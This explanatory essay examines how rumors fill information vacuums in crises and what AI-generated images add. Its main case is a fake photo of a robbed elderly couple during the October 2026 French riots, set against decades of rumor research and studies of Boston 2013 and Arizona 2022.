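# Information vacuums and the impact of AI-generated media in crises

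## Rumors, information vacuums and synthetic media

After an attack, a disaster or the outbreak of a war, people want to know what happened sooner than police, hospitals and newsrooms can tell them. Rumors fill the gap, as they did long before computers. Almost anyone can now add to them by using artificial intelligence to make photographs, videos and voice recordings of events that never happened. These fakes may make crises worse, or they may mostly replace other falsehoods that would have spread anyway. A case from France in October 2026 shows why the question is hard to settle.

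### The couple at the Place de la République

On Saturday 17 October 2026, protests in France over the cost of living turned into clashes and looting. Leduc (2026), in *Rumeur ou drame avéré*, reported nearly 1,800 arrests and about 1,500 looted or damaged shops. That evening, the rolling-news channel BFMTV was broadcasting live from Paris when its police and justice consultant, Dominique Rizet, began relaying messages from police officers. He said that victims of looting were phoning police stations in tears. He also said he had just read, in what he called police information, that a couple aged about 80 had been attacked at the Place de la République, robbed, and left almost naked.

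The fact-checking site Lead Stories transcribed the 34-second clip in *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026). Rizet did not claim to have witnessed anything. The screen behind the story showed barricades, debris, police and firefighters, but no elderly couple. He told viewers to expect many more things of this kind in the coming hours.

Several police unions and public figures repeated the story, and within two hours, by Leduc's account, it was the most discussed subject on the social network X. By the next evening it had reached Russia, where Lenta.ru's *Во время беспорядков в Париже пожилую пару ограбили и оставили полураздетыми* (2026) presented the robbery as fact in its headline. Lenta.ru got the story from the news agency RIA Novosti, which got it from BFMTV.

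*AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Observers team at the broadcaster France 24 traced one of the images to a montage on the website Infos-Israel.news, which had labeled it as AI content. *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, a fact-check by Summers for the Australian news agency AAP, draws on the same investigation and adds that an Israeli account posted the image to X on 17 October with a flag marking it as AI content. The caption described "a Parisian elderly couple left in their underwear" near the presidential palace, which is in a different part of Paris from the square that Rizet named.

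The image lost its label as people copied it. On 18 October the X account @WarMonitor3 posted it and described it as a widely circulating photograph of the couple getting help from police. Others took the same masked figures for the attackers. Zaki (2026), in *Fake et intox record ont cherché à ternir les manifs en France*, describes a picture of hooded rioters who have stripped two old people, and Israelinfo's *Пожилая пара в нижнем белье* calls the figures robbers. This disagreement did not stop the image from spreading.

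One X post carrying an image of the couple had passed 3 million views by 19 October, according to EconoTimes, which cites the French outlet TF1 Info. Zaki, citing the Belgian and Luxembourg hub of the European Digital Media Observatory, gives 10 million views for the image by 25 October. The two figures don't show a growth rate, because the first covers a single post and the second covers the image as a whole. A view also records only that a screen displayed the picture, and the viewer may have seen it before or thought it was fake.

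The first official answers in these accounts came on 19 October. Leduc reported that morning that neither the Paris police prefecture nor the prosecutor had a complaint on file, and that the city's emergency services had no record of helping two undressed octogenarians at the square. The prosecutor's office told TF1 Info the same day that it had no information supporting the alleged assault, and urged caution. Nearly a week later, Zaki still could not find a complaint or any corroboration.

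Most of the fact-checks came out at about the same time as the official answers. Maldita.es published *No, esta imagen de una pareja de ancianos semidesnudos tras ser "asaltados* (2026) on 19 October, and Lead Stories published its fact-check the same day. The British charity Full Fact followed on the 21st and Summers on the 26th. Theodosiou's *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (2026) appeared on the 28th, eleven days after the riots.

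Their evidence leaves no doubt that the picture is AI-generated. Lead Stories ran the copy from X through two detectors. One found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed and that OpenAI and others also add to their images. The other, OpenAI's own checker, identified the image as made with OpenAI tools. The picture also has visible faults. The woman's hand is malformed, two of the figures share one pair of legs, and France 24 noticed a street bollard unlike those usually found in Paris.

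Showing that the photograph is fake does not prove that the alleged robbery never happened. Full Fact, in *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026), separates the finding that AI made the image from the fact that no official report confirms such an attack. Somebody may have robbed an elderly couple that night without the couple going to the police.

### Which came first?

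The role of the images depends largely on whether the allegation was already circulating when they appeared. They may have started the story if they came first, but otherwise they illustrated one that people were already telling.

EconoTimes states that the allegation came before the pictures, but it gives no clock times. The broadcast and the first known post both date from 17 October, and neither Lead Stories nor Summers gives an hour for the post, so it remains unclear which came first.

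Zaki writes that BFMTV relayed the image itself on 17 October, which would put it on national television on the first evening. But Lead Stories is more reliable on this point because it examined the clip, which does not show the couple.

The circumstantial evidence favors EconoTimes's account. Rizet spoke of a message he had read and did not mention a photograph. The image matches his story in its unusual details (two people of that age, nearly undressed, in the street), and the simplest explanation is that whoever made it had heard the story. The wrong location also fits, since people easily get places wrong when they retell a story. However, the published record does not rule out the reverse, that an officer saw the image online, took it for real and described it in the message Rizet read on air.

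Two points are more certain. The allegation reached people independently of the picture, since BFMTV's viewers heard it without one and Lenta.ru attributed it to the broadcast. The unlabeled copy that both Lead Stories and Summers cite dates from 18 October, the day after Rizet spoke.

### Rumor, falsehood and deliberate falsehood

Rizet relayed a rumor, which is an unconfirmed report that people pass on because it concerns something that matters to them. Rumors sometimes prove true. Social psychologists have a formula, the law of rumor, for how far a rumor will travel. It combines how important the subject is to people with how unclear the evidence is.

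Misinformation is false content, whatever the person sharing it believes. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads knowing it is false. The same image can change category as people share it. The image of the couple was a reckless illustration while it carried its AI label, and became misinformation when @WarMonitor3 presented it as a photograph. It was disinformation only if someone who knew its origin hid that origin when sharing it, and nobody has shown that anyone did.

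Many of those who spread AI-generated images of the October protests had no evident plan to deceive. Loupia (2026), in *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées... l’IA s’invite*, found that elected officials and a police union shared such images without checking them. The images included one of a girl with a misspelled placard, who had not marched, and one of a Pink Panther in front of a riot-police truck.

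An information vacuum is a period in which people want news about an event and reliable sources do not supply it. A vacuum can exist around one question even when news about everything else is plentiful. On the night of 17 October, France had continuous live television and hours of footage of burning barricades, but only one man reading from his phone addressed whether anyone had attacked an old couple at République. As far as these accounts show, there was then no official answer for about a day and a half.

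The pictures of the couple are synthetic media, meaning images, video, audio or text that AI has made or substantially altered. Such material is also commonly called "AI-generated content". Synthetic media is only part of what misleads people in a crisis. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, found that material circulating as scenes of the riots was either AI-generated or old imagery that had nothing to do with France.

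The second sort is recycled footage: real images or video from another time, place or context that someone presents as showing the current event. It can be recent, and it can come from established news channels. When protests resumed on 24 October, the news channel CNews showed masked demonstrators in Tirana, the capital of Albania, but its presenter placed them at the Porte d'Italie in Paris and described them as future rioters. On the same day, the public channel Franceinfo showed Albanian police using water cannon and presented the scene as live from Lyon. Zaki reports that Franceinfo corrected itself after three minutes and CNews after about fifteen, and that CNews blamed a control-room mix-up between international video feeds.

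Some of the false reports included no images. On 18 October, the journalist Paul Amar said on CNews that looters had targeted Jewish-owned shops and spared Muslim-owned ones. Zaki lists this claim among the month's false rumors.

### What would have happened without the pictures?

The fabricated image of the couple drew millions of views, but the number of views does not measure the harm it did. Anyone judging the danger of synthetic media needs to estimate its marginal effect, which is the difference between what people saw, believed and did and what they would have seen, believed and done without it. This can only be estimated because there is no record of what would have happened if nobody had generated the images.

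People would have seen the BFMTV clip and the police unions' posts. Someone might have attached an old photograph of a different victim, since other unrelated footage was circulating freely.

The picture's effect on belief is harder to judge. Some people had already accepted the story on Rizet's word, so the picture could at most have made it more vivid for them. Others may have seen the story only through the picture. Summers describes an Australian man who included it in a video about the riots and called the scene humiliating for the couple and for Western civilization. The same video contained another AI-generated image, an aerial view of Paris in flames in which the Seine is missing. The man had a lot to say about France and would probably have made some video anyway, but it is unclear how persuasive he would have been without the two synthetic images.

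Israelinfo reports that right-wing politicians and bloggers in France, Israel and other countries referred to the photograph in their speeches. According to EconoTimes, France 24 found far-right accounts pairing the pictures with unsupported claims about the victims' religion and the attackers' identity. None of these reports describes an assault or a demonstration that the picture set off. This is weak evidence that the picture was harmless, since nobody seems to have looked for such effects systematically.

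There are three general accounts of what synthetic media does in a crisis, and each gives a different reading of the French case.

On the supply account, synthetic media does harm mainly by making falsehoods easier to produce, more plentiful and more realistic. No known camera recorded the scene at République, so without an image generator there would have been no photograph to share. The generator turned a few seconds of television hearsay into an image that people in Australia could take for proof.

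According to the demand account, the harm comes from people's unmet wish for news, and synthetic media mostly replaces other false material. Its defenders can point to those first two hours on X, which Leduc attributes to the broadcast. People were frightened and angry and wanted to know how bad the night had been. On this view, without the picture they would have shared the clip instead, with much the same result.

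According to the interaction account, synthetic media has a large effect when news is missing but little effect when it is plentiful. If so, the picture should have mattered most between the evening of 17 October and the official replies of the 19th, and much less afterwards. The French figures cannot confirm this because they do not separate views before the replies from views after them, or measure how the picture affected viewers' beliefs.

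If EconoTimes is right about the order of events, the timing favors the demand account. Timing alone does not settle the question, because a picture that appears after a rumor has started can still spread it to people the words would never have reached, or convince people who had doubted it. Fully testing the three accounts requires comparisons that a single case cannot provide.

The best use of effort depends on which account is right. If the supply account is right, the priority is to restrict the generators, for example by making them refuse to depict fresh atrocities in named places or by making their labels harder to lose. (The image of the couple originally carried a visible flag and an invisible watermark, but the flag disappeared when others reposted the image, and the watermark helped only people who checked for it.) If the demand account is right, such restrictions will mostly send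 people to other false material, and the money would be better spent on a press office that can report within the hour that no ambulance went to République. If the interaction account is right, both kinds of effort should focus on the first hours and on the questions that nobody has yet answered.

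## Estimating how strongly people want news in a crisis

The demand account and the interaction account both depend on how strongly people want news that they cannot get. No instrument measures this in the first hours after an explosion or an attack, so researchers have to infer it from conditions that are easier to observe, such as what is still unclear and whom it affects. Psychologists and sociologists have studied these conditions since the 1930s, and they agree much more about which ones matter than about how they combine.

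### The law of rumor

In early 1942, Americans were telling one another that the Japanese had wiped out the fleet at Pearl Harbor, that Hawaii was in enemy hands and that Washington did not dare admit the losses. The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman wanted to know why such stories spread so widely. Their answer appeared in a 1945 paper, which Schramm (1954) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*: the more a subject matters to people, and the less clear the facts about it are, the more rumor there will be. In a book two years later they gave this as a formula, the law of rumor:

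R ~ i × a

R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. The sign ~ means "varies with".

To see how the formula works, suppose a fertilizer warehouse catches fire next to a town, and people ask whether the smoke is poisonous. Importance and ambiguity each range from 0 to 10. After an hour, the fire service publishes its first air readings. They are incomplete, but they halve the ambiguity for everyone who did not already know the answer.

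| Who is asking | Importance | Ambiguity before and after | Product before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families downwind | 9 | 8, then 4 | 72, then 36 |
| People in a distant city | 2 | 8, then 4 | 16, then 8 |
| A chemist with a full analysis of the smoke | 9 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Someone with no interest in the fire | 0 | 8, then 4 | 0, then 0 |

The bulletin halves the product in both the town and the distant city, but the product falls by 36 points in the town and only 8 in the city. If Allport and Postman had added the two factors instead of multiplying them, the score would have fallen by 4 points in each place, from 17 to 13 in the town and from 10 to 6 in the city. Multiplying the factors therefore implies that a bulletin does the most good when it answers the questions people care about most.

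The formula also explains what happens when one factor is zero. The chemist is as worried about the smoke as anyone but has nothing to guess at, while the uninterested person is uncertain about the smoke but has no reason to guess. Under this formula, neither will trade rumors about it, however high the other factor is.

A bulletin can also make people want more news. Suppose families upwind had thought the smoke would not affect them, so its importance was 4 and its ambiguity was 8, for a product of 32. The bulletin halves the ambiguity to 4, but its advice to shut their windows raises the importance to 9, so the product rises to 36.

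*Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007) describes a similar case at a General Motors plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan. The company announced that the plant would soon close, but did not explain why, when or how. Workers then told each other that it would stay open to build the Saturn or the next Chevrolet Monte Carlo, or that the Japanese would take it over. The announcement was official and clear, but it raised several new questions for workers about their jobs.

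### Importance and ambiguity have no units

The arithmetic in the warehouse example is easy because the numbers are made up. In a real crisis, importance and ambiguity have no natural units, unlike length, which can be measured in meters.

Two researchers could measure how much the same bulletin reduces ambiguity and get different results. One might ask townspeople to rate their uncertainty out of 10 and find that the average drops from 8 to 6. The other might count the explanations in circulation and find that they drop from four to one. The law would predict a 25% fall in rumor using the first measure and a 75% fall using the second. The amount of rumor is also hard to define. It could mean the number of different stories, the number of times people tell them, or the number of people who have heard one.

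Better questionnaires would not fix this. Multiplying two numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so R = i × a means the same as log R = log i + log a. If the scales have no natural units, a researcher can just as well use the logarithms as the scores, which turns the product into a sum. The contrast between the town and the distant city also disappears, because halving a number always reduces its logarithm by the same amount.

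In his encyclopedia article *Rumor*, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani accepted that Allport and Postman's formula includes the important variables, but remarked that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship between them. Allport and Postman had adapted the formula from Douglas McGregor's 1938 work on how people predict social events, rather than deriving it from data on rumors.

One of the law's predictions still holds after a change of scale, because zero has no logarithm. There should be no rumor where people do not care about the subject or where the evidence leaves no doubt. *How Idle is Idle Talk?* (Donovan, 2007), a history of rumor research, recounts a case that seems to break this rule. In the summer of 1969, a story spread that Paul McCartney of the Beatles had died in a car accident in 1966 and been replaced by a lookalike named William Campbell. McCartney was alive, which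 should have left no doubt, but debunking the story only reinforced its claim of a cover-up.

A defender of the law can reasonably reply that the evidence was ambiguous to people who distrusted the newspapers, but defining ambiguity as whatever believers feel makes the law impossible to disprove, because any rumor that spreads then counts as proof of enough ambiguity. Donovan more usefully concludes that people sometimes create the ambiguity themselves. Anyone estimating demand therefore cannot assume that people regard a question as closed because the public record is clear.

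Studies of importance have also produced conflicting results. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) studied a girls' school where the principal abruptly took four students out of class. The researchers planted a rumor linking the removals to missing examination papers. Girls to whom the matter was important passed the rumor on far more often and came up with far more new rumors of their own.

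But *Consumer Rumors and Corporate Communications* (Steele, Smith and McBroom, 1999) reviews other research in which people were more willing to pass on rumors they considered unimportant. This is probably because they want to avoid embarrassment. They might have to face angry friends after spreading a serious story that turns out to be false, but nobody minds much if the story was a silly one.

These findings are compatible if wanting news and spreading rumors are partly separate. A parent may be desperate to know whether a school is safe and still hesitate to repeat what a neighbor said about it. The amount of talk would then understate how much people want news about the most serious questions. The school experiment also doesn't test whether importance multiplies ambiguity or adds to it. Schachter and Burdick compared more and less important issues, but confusion was widespread in both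 cases. They would also have needed girls who knew why the principal had removed the four students.

### What Roosevelt's speech did to the Pearl Harbor rumors

Allport and Postman had one piece of evidence, obtained almost by accident, on what happens when an official source speaks. On 20 February 1942 they asked about 200 college students whether the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the official report had stated, and 68% said yes. Three days later President Roosevelt devoted an entire broadcast to denying the rumors and repeating the official account. On 25 February the researchers put the same question to a comparable group. About two thirds of those who had missed the speech believed the losses were greater, compared with about 44% of those who knew of it.

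This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison because the survey included students who missed the speech, and their opinion had hardly changed in five days. However, nobody assigned students to hear the President, and those who tuned in may have trusted him more to begin with. If so, the speech had less effect than the 24-point gap suggests. The survey also measured what students believed, whereas the law concerns how much rumor circulates.

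Even on the generous reading, a national address by the head of state left more than four in ten of the people it reached unconvinced. Allport and Postman attributed this to distrust, because people knew that the wartime government was censoring the news. They distinguished distrust from two other sources of ambiguity, a lack of news and conflicting reports that seemed equally credible.

The distinction matters when estimating demand because more news does not relieve all three equally. A bulletin helps when there has been none, but one that contradicts four earlier bulletins may leave people more confused. Donovan cites Ralph Rosnow and Gary Fine, who argued in 1976 that plentiful news can add to the confusion in a country with a free and divided press. She also cites Terry Ann Knopf's study of rumors in the American race riots of 1967 to 1969. Knopf thought that much of the ambiguity in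 a riot comes from the conflict behind it, so each side finds the same event unclear in its own way. If Knopf is right, counting the missing facts will underestimate demand for news when a crisis follows an old division between groups.

### Demand that outruns supply

Shibutani, who studied rumor among Japanese Americans in wartime internment camps, called rumors "improvised news". In his account, people ordinarily get news from authoritative sources such as the press, and they turn to each other when they want more than those sources supply. Censorship, cut telephone lines and slow officials all lead to rumor because they leave people with less news than they want.

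An information vacuum is closer to the demand for news minus the supply than to a product of the two. A newsroom that easily meets a town's demand on an ordinary day can fall far short on the day of a fire, even if it produces just as much, because people want more news. A vacuum could form in Paris despite the heavy coverage for the same reason.

Shibutani's theory also explains more than the law does about where demand comes from. Information becomes urgent when it could affect a decision people have to make, and the urgency fades once they have settled the question. His example is a rumor in Port Jervis, New York, in 1955. A week after severe floods, people heard that a dam was about to burst and streamed out of the town. Most turned first to friends and relatives, but some shouted warnings to anyone within range.

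A smaller study also found that people with a personal stake in a rumor were more likely to have heard it. Leon Festinger and colleagues, whose 1948 work Shibutani summarizes, studied a rumor in a housing project that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Of the residents with children aged one to five, 62% had heard it, compared with 28% of the others. These parents had a choice to make about the school, but they probably also had more contact with people involved in it, so the gap reflects their opportunities to hear the rumor as well as their wish to know.

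The best survey evidence comes from Memphis, Tennessee. In 1990 Iben Browning predicted a massive earthquake on the New Madrid fault around 3 December. Before that date, the Disaster Research Center surveyed a random sample of 1,042 Memphis households. *Testing Shibutani's Prediction Of Information Seeking Behavior In Rumor* (2001) uses the answers to check several theories, and reports that people who made more use of formal sources, such as the media, also made more use of informal ones.

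This supports Shibutani's prediction, but it counts against the simple explanation that people gossip because they have not seen the news. If that were so, the people who followed the news most keenly should have needed their neighbors least. Instead, people who badly want to know something seem to try every source. A large audience for official bulletins may therefore be a sign that people are looking elsewhere too.

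Two other results from Memphis complicate the theory. People's use of informal sources depended on the networks they had, so two equally worried residents might hear very different amounts of rumor. A large number of households had also used neither kind of source, apparently making no effort to find out about a disaster predicted for their own city on a specific date. Browning's earthquake was only a forecast, and surely fewer people would be indifferent to a fire they could see from their windows. Still, an estimate that assumes everyone in the danger zone is searching for news will be too high.

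### Wanting an answer without having a decision to make

Most of the people who discussed the couple at the Place de la République were not going to the square and had no decision to make that depended on knowing the truth. So Shibutani's emphasis on pending decisions does not explain why the story became the most discussed subject on X.

Allport and Postman report Robert Knapp's analysis of 1,000 American wartime rumors from 1942. He classed 66% as hostile stories about some group, such as the Army, an ally or a minority, 25% as expressions of fear, and 2% as wishful. The other 7% fit no category. A rumor that Jews were evading the draft did not help anyone decide what to do. Allport and Postman thought it explained a family's hardship by giving them someone to blame, and that saying it aloud brought some relief.

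DiFonzo and Bordia describe two kinds of control that a rumor can give people. The first is the ability to act on a threat, as when people hear that a dam is about to burst and leave. When they can do nothing about a threat, a rumor may still help them interpret it, for example by preparing them for the worst. They cite one study of university rumors in which every rumor had themes of this second kind of control.

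An estimate of demand should therefore separate practical questions from emotional ones. A reliable answer will usually satisfy a family that wants to know whether to evacuate, and the family will stop asking once it has left. Someone who wants a story that makes sense of their anger may have no use for an answer from the police prefecture. The demand account relies on both kinds of demand, but the assumption that confirmed news will end the demand is safe only for practical questions like the family's.

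### Fear, belief and critical sense

The law of rumor has no term for how carefully people think. In 1953 the psychologist Chorus proposed dividing the product of importance and ambiguity by c, the critical sense of the people concerned, so that R ~ i × a × 1/c. In the warehouse example, a town with twice the critical sense would have half the rumor. Critical sense has no units either, but it addresses something importance and ambiguity leave out, which is whether people who badly want news will accept anything they hear.

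Allport and Postman's experiments suggested that people who rely on rumor might as well accept anything. An audience member described a slide with about twenty details to a volunteer who could not see it. The volunteer repeated the description to another person, and so on through six or seven people. Allport and Postman ran the experiment with more than forty groups, including students, soldiers and police officers. After five or six retellings, about 70% of the details were gone. They concluded that rumor is never a valid guide to belief or conduct.

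By contrast, Shibutani reports that Theodore Caplow found many rumors among American soldiers in the South Pacific grew more accurate as they spread. Men in danger tried to check what they heard, and they dropped details that officials denied. The rumors moved along a few regular paths, and the soldiers stopped listening to anyone who had proved unreliable.

The laboratory design probably explains much of this disagreement. Allport and Postman listed five ways their experiment differed from real life, and argued that four of them should make the laboratory rumor more accurate than a real one. The exception was that their volunteers could not ask questions. Caplow's soldiers could ask questions, and they also had time, a strong reason to be accurate and long experience of one another. Schachter and Burdick found no distortion in the school they studied, but the rumor they planted was short,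 and Allport and Postman had noticed that short statements change little when retold.

People lack the soldiers' advantages in the first hours of a crisis. Shibutani concluded from a large number of cases that people judge reports critically when excitement is mild and relax their standards when it is intense, as in a catastrophe. New channels then form between people who have no record of each other's reliability, as when someone reads a stranger's post on X.

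Jamuna Prasad treated fear as central to rumor well before Allport and Postman wrote. He studied the rumors that followed the great Indian earthquake of 1934. Dunn and Allen (2005), in *Rumors, Urban Legends and Internet Hoaxes*, summarize his theory as four conditions: anxiety, uncertainty, importance and belief. Under this theory, rumor should peak when anxiety peaks and fade as people calm down. Prasad also thought that as fear and uncertainty rise, the people who care most about a subject become the least able to judge what they hear about it.

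Bordia and DiFonzo (2002), in *When social psychology became less social*, argue that he had correctly identified the basic variables, and that American researchers in the 1940s passed over his work because they preferred to study individuals. But all four variables rise at once after an earthquake, so a collection of earthquake rumors cannot show which of them causes rumors to spread.

Rosnow returned to much the same list in 1991, after a series of experiments. In his revision, people generate and pass on rumors when four things combine: personal anxiety, general uncertainty, credulity (how readily they believe the rumor) and involvement in the outcome. Involvement replaced importance, which researchers had found hard to measure.

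Several experiments isolate anxiety better than an earthquake can:

- Anthony (1973), in *Anxiety and Rumor*, gave a rumor to four groups of eight people, whom she had sorted into high or low anxiety with a standard questionnaire. The rumor traveled further in the anxious groups, although the groups did not differ significantly in how important they thought the subject was.
- Jaeger, Anthony and Rosnow moved the test into college classes in 1980 with a planted rumor that students had been caught smoking marijuana during final exams. Anxious students repeated it more often than calm ones.
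- Walker and Beckerle (1987), in *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, created the anxiety themselves. Of 24 students waiting to retake an exam orally, half watched a classmate fail and half went over easy sample questions. The frightened students repeated rumors more eagerly.
- PsyPost's *Heightened anxiety makes people more prone to share claims on social media* (2023) describes a recent version. Participants wrote for two minutes about something that made them either very anxious or relaxed, then saw six Facebook posts attributed to Fox News or MSNBC. The posts were a mix of accurate, false and corrective ones, and anxious participants were more willing to share.

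The experiments by Walker and Beckerle and in the PsyPost report are more informative because researchers who induce fear can choose at random whom to make anxious, rather than comparing people who differ in temperament. But these experiments are small or artificial, and an exam is very different from a shooting.

Two studies of real emergencies give a different result. In *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2006) examined rumors that followed a college student's sudden death from meningitis and rumors that spread during the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. They mainly compared the rumors each person passed on with those the person kept to themselves. In both cases, whether people believed a rumor strongly affected whether they passed it on. The anxiety a particular rumor caused typically had no overall effect, although in one of the studies people who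 were more anxious about the situation in general passed on more rumors.

Pezzo and Beckstead also found that belief mattered most for the rumors that caused the most anxiety. This was unexpected because, according to Steele and colleagues, the earlier theory held that very frightened people will repeat a rumor whether or not it seems true.

These are only two events, but they are much closer to the crises in question than a classroom is. If their result holds generally, frightened people still choose between stories based on which ones they find believable. This gives some support to the interaction account. If so, a convincing fake picture, which can make a rumor more believable, would have its largest effect when people are most afraid. Neither study tested pictures, so this is an inference.

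### A checklist for the first hours

Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird of the University of Washington have turned this older research into a tool, which they describe in *Rumors Have Rules* (2023). It scores a rumor on factors including how uncertain and significant its subject is, how much people trust official information, how new and emotionally powerful the rumor is, and how much opportunity ordinary people have to take part. They adapted it for American election officials. Its main advantage is that officials can use it before anyone knows whether a rumor is true.

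Spiro and Starbird illustrate their framework with an episode from 1954, when drivers in Bellingham, Washington, found pits in their windshields. Within a week people around Seattle, 90 miles away, were finding them too, and some blamed fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. The case scores high on nearly every part of the framework, but it is easy to fit a framework to a rumor already known to have spread. A real test would also include high-scoring rumors that did not spread, and they do not report such a test.

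The same caution applies to the five questions below, which cover only the demand side. Their answers should not go into a single score, because nobody knows how to weight them against each other. The answers are more useful for ranking what people still want to know in a crisis, and they need updating after each bulletin. The warehouse fire is the example.

1. What is unknown? List each open question separately, in the words people are using: "Is the smoke poisonous?", "Is the school open?" Note whether news on it is missing, contradictory or distrusted. Strike a question off only when the people asking it have an answer they accept. The total amount of coverage is a poor guide.

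2. Who is affected? Estimate how many people have something at stake in each answer, and find out where they talk to one another. Parents at the school may share a single messaging group and hear everything within minutes, while an elderly man living alone hears nothing. Count separately the onlookers for whom the fire is ammunition in an existing quarrel, for instance over who owns the warehouse. They may far outnumber the residents, and air readings will not satisfy them.

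3. What decision do they face, and by when? Families downwind must choose whether to leave, and parents whether to fetch their children. Practical demand should be highest just before such a deadline and fall after it. If there is no decision, demand may still be strong, but it is more likely to be a wish for an explanation or a culprit.

4. Whom do they trust? Name the source that these particular people would believe about this particular question, and check whether it has spoken. It may be a local doctor or a union rather than the fire service. Check also what the source is relying on. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, as DiFonzo and Bordia recall, the news media reported false stories of killings and rapes in New Orleans on the word of the mayor and the police chief.

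5. When is confirmed news due? Find out who is establishing the answer and get a clock time from them. If nobody is working on the question, as may have been the case with the couple in Paris on the night of the riots, record that too, because the vacuum then has no scheduled end. Compare the time with the deadline in question 3. If the full air analysis will arrive at six o'clock and parents have to decide at three, they will make the decision on whatever they have heard by then.

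## Finding where an image enters the making of a rumor

Parents who must decide at three o'clock based on what they have heard are relying on an explanation that other people put together. Researchers call this joint effort to explain an unclear event collective sensemaking. A picture can enter the process at several points, and its effect depends on which one. Once a rumor has reached a wide audience with a picture attached, it is hard to tell whether the picture persuaded people or only illustrated what they already believed.

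### How a crowd named the wrong man

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) collected about 10.6 million Twitter posts over the next six days for *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*. In some of these posts, users falsely accused Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, of involvement in the attack.

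The accusation began after the FBI published grainy pictures of two suspects shortly after 5 pm on 18 April and asked the public to identify them. People online had already spent days searching photographs of the scene. That day's New York Post had put two innocent men on its cover under the headline "Bag Men", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boston bombings* (2013).

People then offered evidence. Tripathi had been missing since 16 March, and his family had publicized the search for him on social media. At 7:39 pm a former classmate tweeted that he looked like one of the suspects, and users of the discussion site Reddit took up the comparison.

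A blurred picture of a young man resembles many young men, so the likeness proved little by itself. People gave it meaning through a frame, the prior expectation or story they use to interpret evidence. To anyone who expected the bomber to be in hiding, Tripathi's disappearance looked like a clue.

Others challenged the story or added to it. One user objected that the suspect did not look as tall as Tripathi, who was 6 feet 2. From 8 pm until 2 am, users posted one to three tweets a minute about the accusation, most of them speculative. Shortly before 3 am, two users wrote that the Boston police had named him. The police had not named him, but tweets spreading the accusation jumped from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690.

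One version prevailed at about 6:40 am, when the FBI and news outlets named the real suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. The accusation against Tripathi, who had died weeks before the bombing, largely faded within a few hours.

Genuine photographs raised the question and suggested the wrong answer, but the hundredfold jump followed two short text messages that claimed police authority. A police shootout nearby at the time probably drew more people online, so the messages may not account for the whole increase.

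### Real evidence and faulty frames

The official answer did not end every rumor about the bombing. Some users found photographs of two men at the scene in matching clothes with heavy dark backpacks. They took the men for Navy SEALs, and later for private security contractors, and claimed that the US government had staged the attack. This rumor returned after the police captured the surviving brother. The photographs were real, but the people sharing them already suspected the government.

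*What is going on?* (Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron, 2025) presents a framework for such cases that separates evidence, meaning what people see, read and hear, from the frames they use to interpret it. *Misinformation is more than just bad facts* (Starbird and Prochaska, 2024) explains that new evidence leads people to pick a frame, and that the frame then determines which evidence they notice or ignore. A rumor can therefore mislead because its evidence is false or because its frame is wrong.

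The test case was the 2022 midterm election in Arizona. On election day, tabulation machines in Maricopa County failed to read some ballots. Voters could leave these ballots in a slot called "Box 3" for officials to count elsewhere. This was a routine remedy, but many people online took both the fault and the remedy as signs of fraud.

The researchers sampled 479 tweets from 1.8 million posted on 8 and 9 November. The sample included the 20 most-quoted tweets, comments on them, and a random baseline of 60. Three coders recorded what evidence each tweet offered and what its author did with a frame, such as add, escalate or counter it.

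Of the highly quoted tweets, 82% presented some evidence, compared with 45% of the random sample. Nearly all the tweets about running the election (94%) contained a frame, but only about 39% stated it openly. The most common frame (78%) was that the election lacked integrity. Of the comments, 17% escalated the frame of the tweet they quoted, for example from a badly run election to a stolen one, and 27% pushed back.

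Influential accounts tended to post a piece of evidence without saying what it meant, and commenters would supply the accusation. The paper calls this "call and response". Checking captions is therefore not enough to stop rumors, because a video of a poll worker can set off a false rumor even when the post makes no false claim.

The sample was chosen to include many influential tweets, so these percentages do not show how common each frame was among all 1.8 million. They also come from a country where people had argued about election fraud for two years. People may have fewer frames ready for an event such as a warehouse explosion.

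The pattern extends beyond Arizona. Starbird and Prochaska write that most misleading election rumors come from misinterpretation rather than false or manipulated evidence. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, people posted the same videos and images to support different theories that suited their politics, as Tomson, Haughey and Prochaska (2024) describe in *Online rumors sparked by the Trump assassination attempt spread rapidly*.

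If real footage works this well, many false rumors would survive without image generators, as the demand account holds. But the gap between 82% and 45% suggests that showing evidence helps a rumor, though part of the gap may exist because large accounts post more evidence and get quoted more anyway. Arizona had plenty of real videos, whereas there is no known footage of a robbery at the Place de la République. Image generators should add the most where people have a strong frame but no footage, which fits the interaction account.

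### What Starbird has said about AI

Much of this research covers events before convincing AI video became easy to make, so the balance between false evidence and faulty frames may have shifted. Kate Starbird has addressed AI several times since, including in a February 2025 lecture transcribed as *A Spotlight on Rumors*. She showed a synthetic image from that January's Los Angeles fires, recognizable as fake by an extra letter D. She said such images had filled online spaces but were only one source of falsehood, alongside claims that someone had planned the fires and hundreds of rumors meant to score political points. In her view, these dynamics were more than a decade old and had, if anything, got worse.

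In a 2026 interview for WPSU's *Crowdsourcing Reality*, she said she increasingly uses "propaganda" as an umbrella term because much of what she studies no longer fits "disinformation", especially since the arrival of AI. She said people need tools that show who created a piece of content and how it spread, and that AI makes this need "head-exploding". But her main emphasis has not changed. *From online rumors to participatory disinformation* (Pistorius, 2026) quotes her keynote lecture on people who are "also misled through faulty frames".

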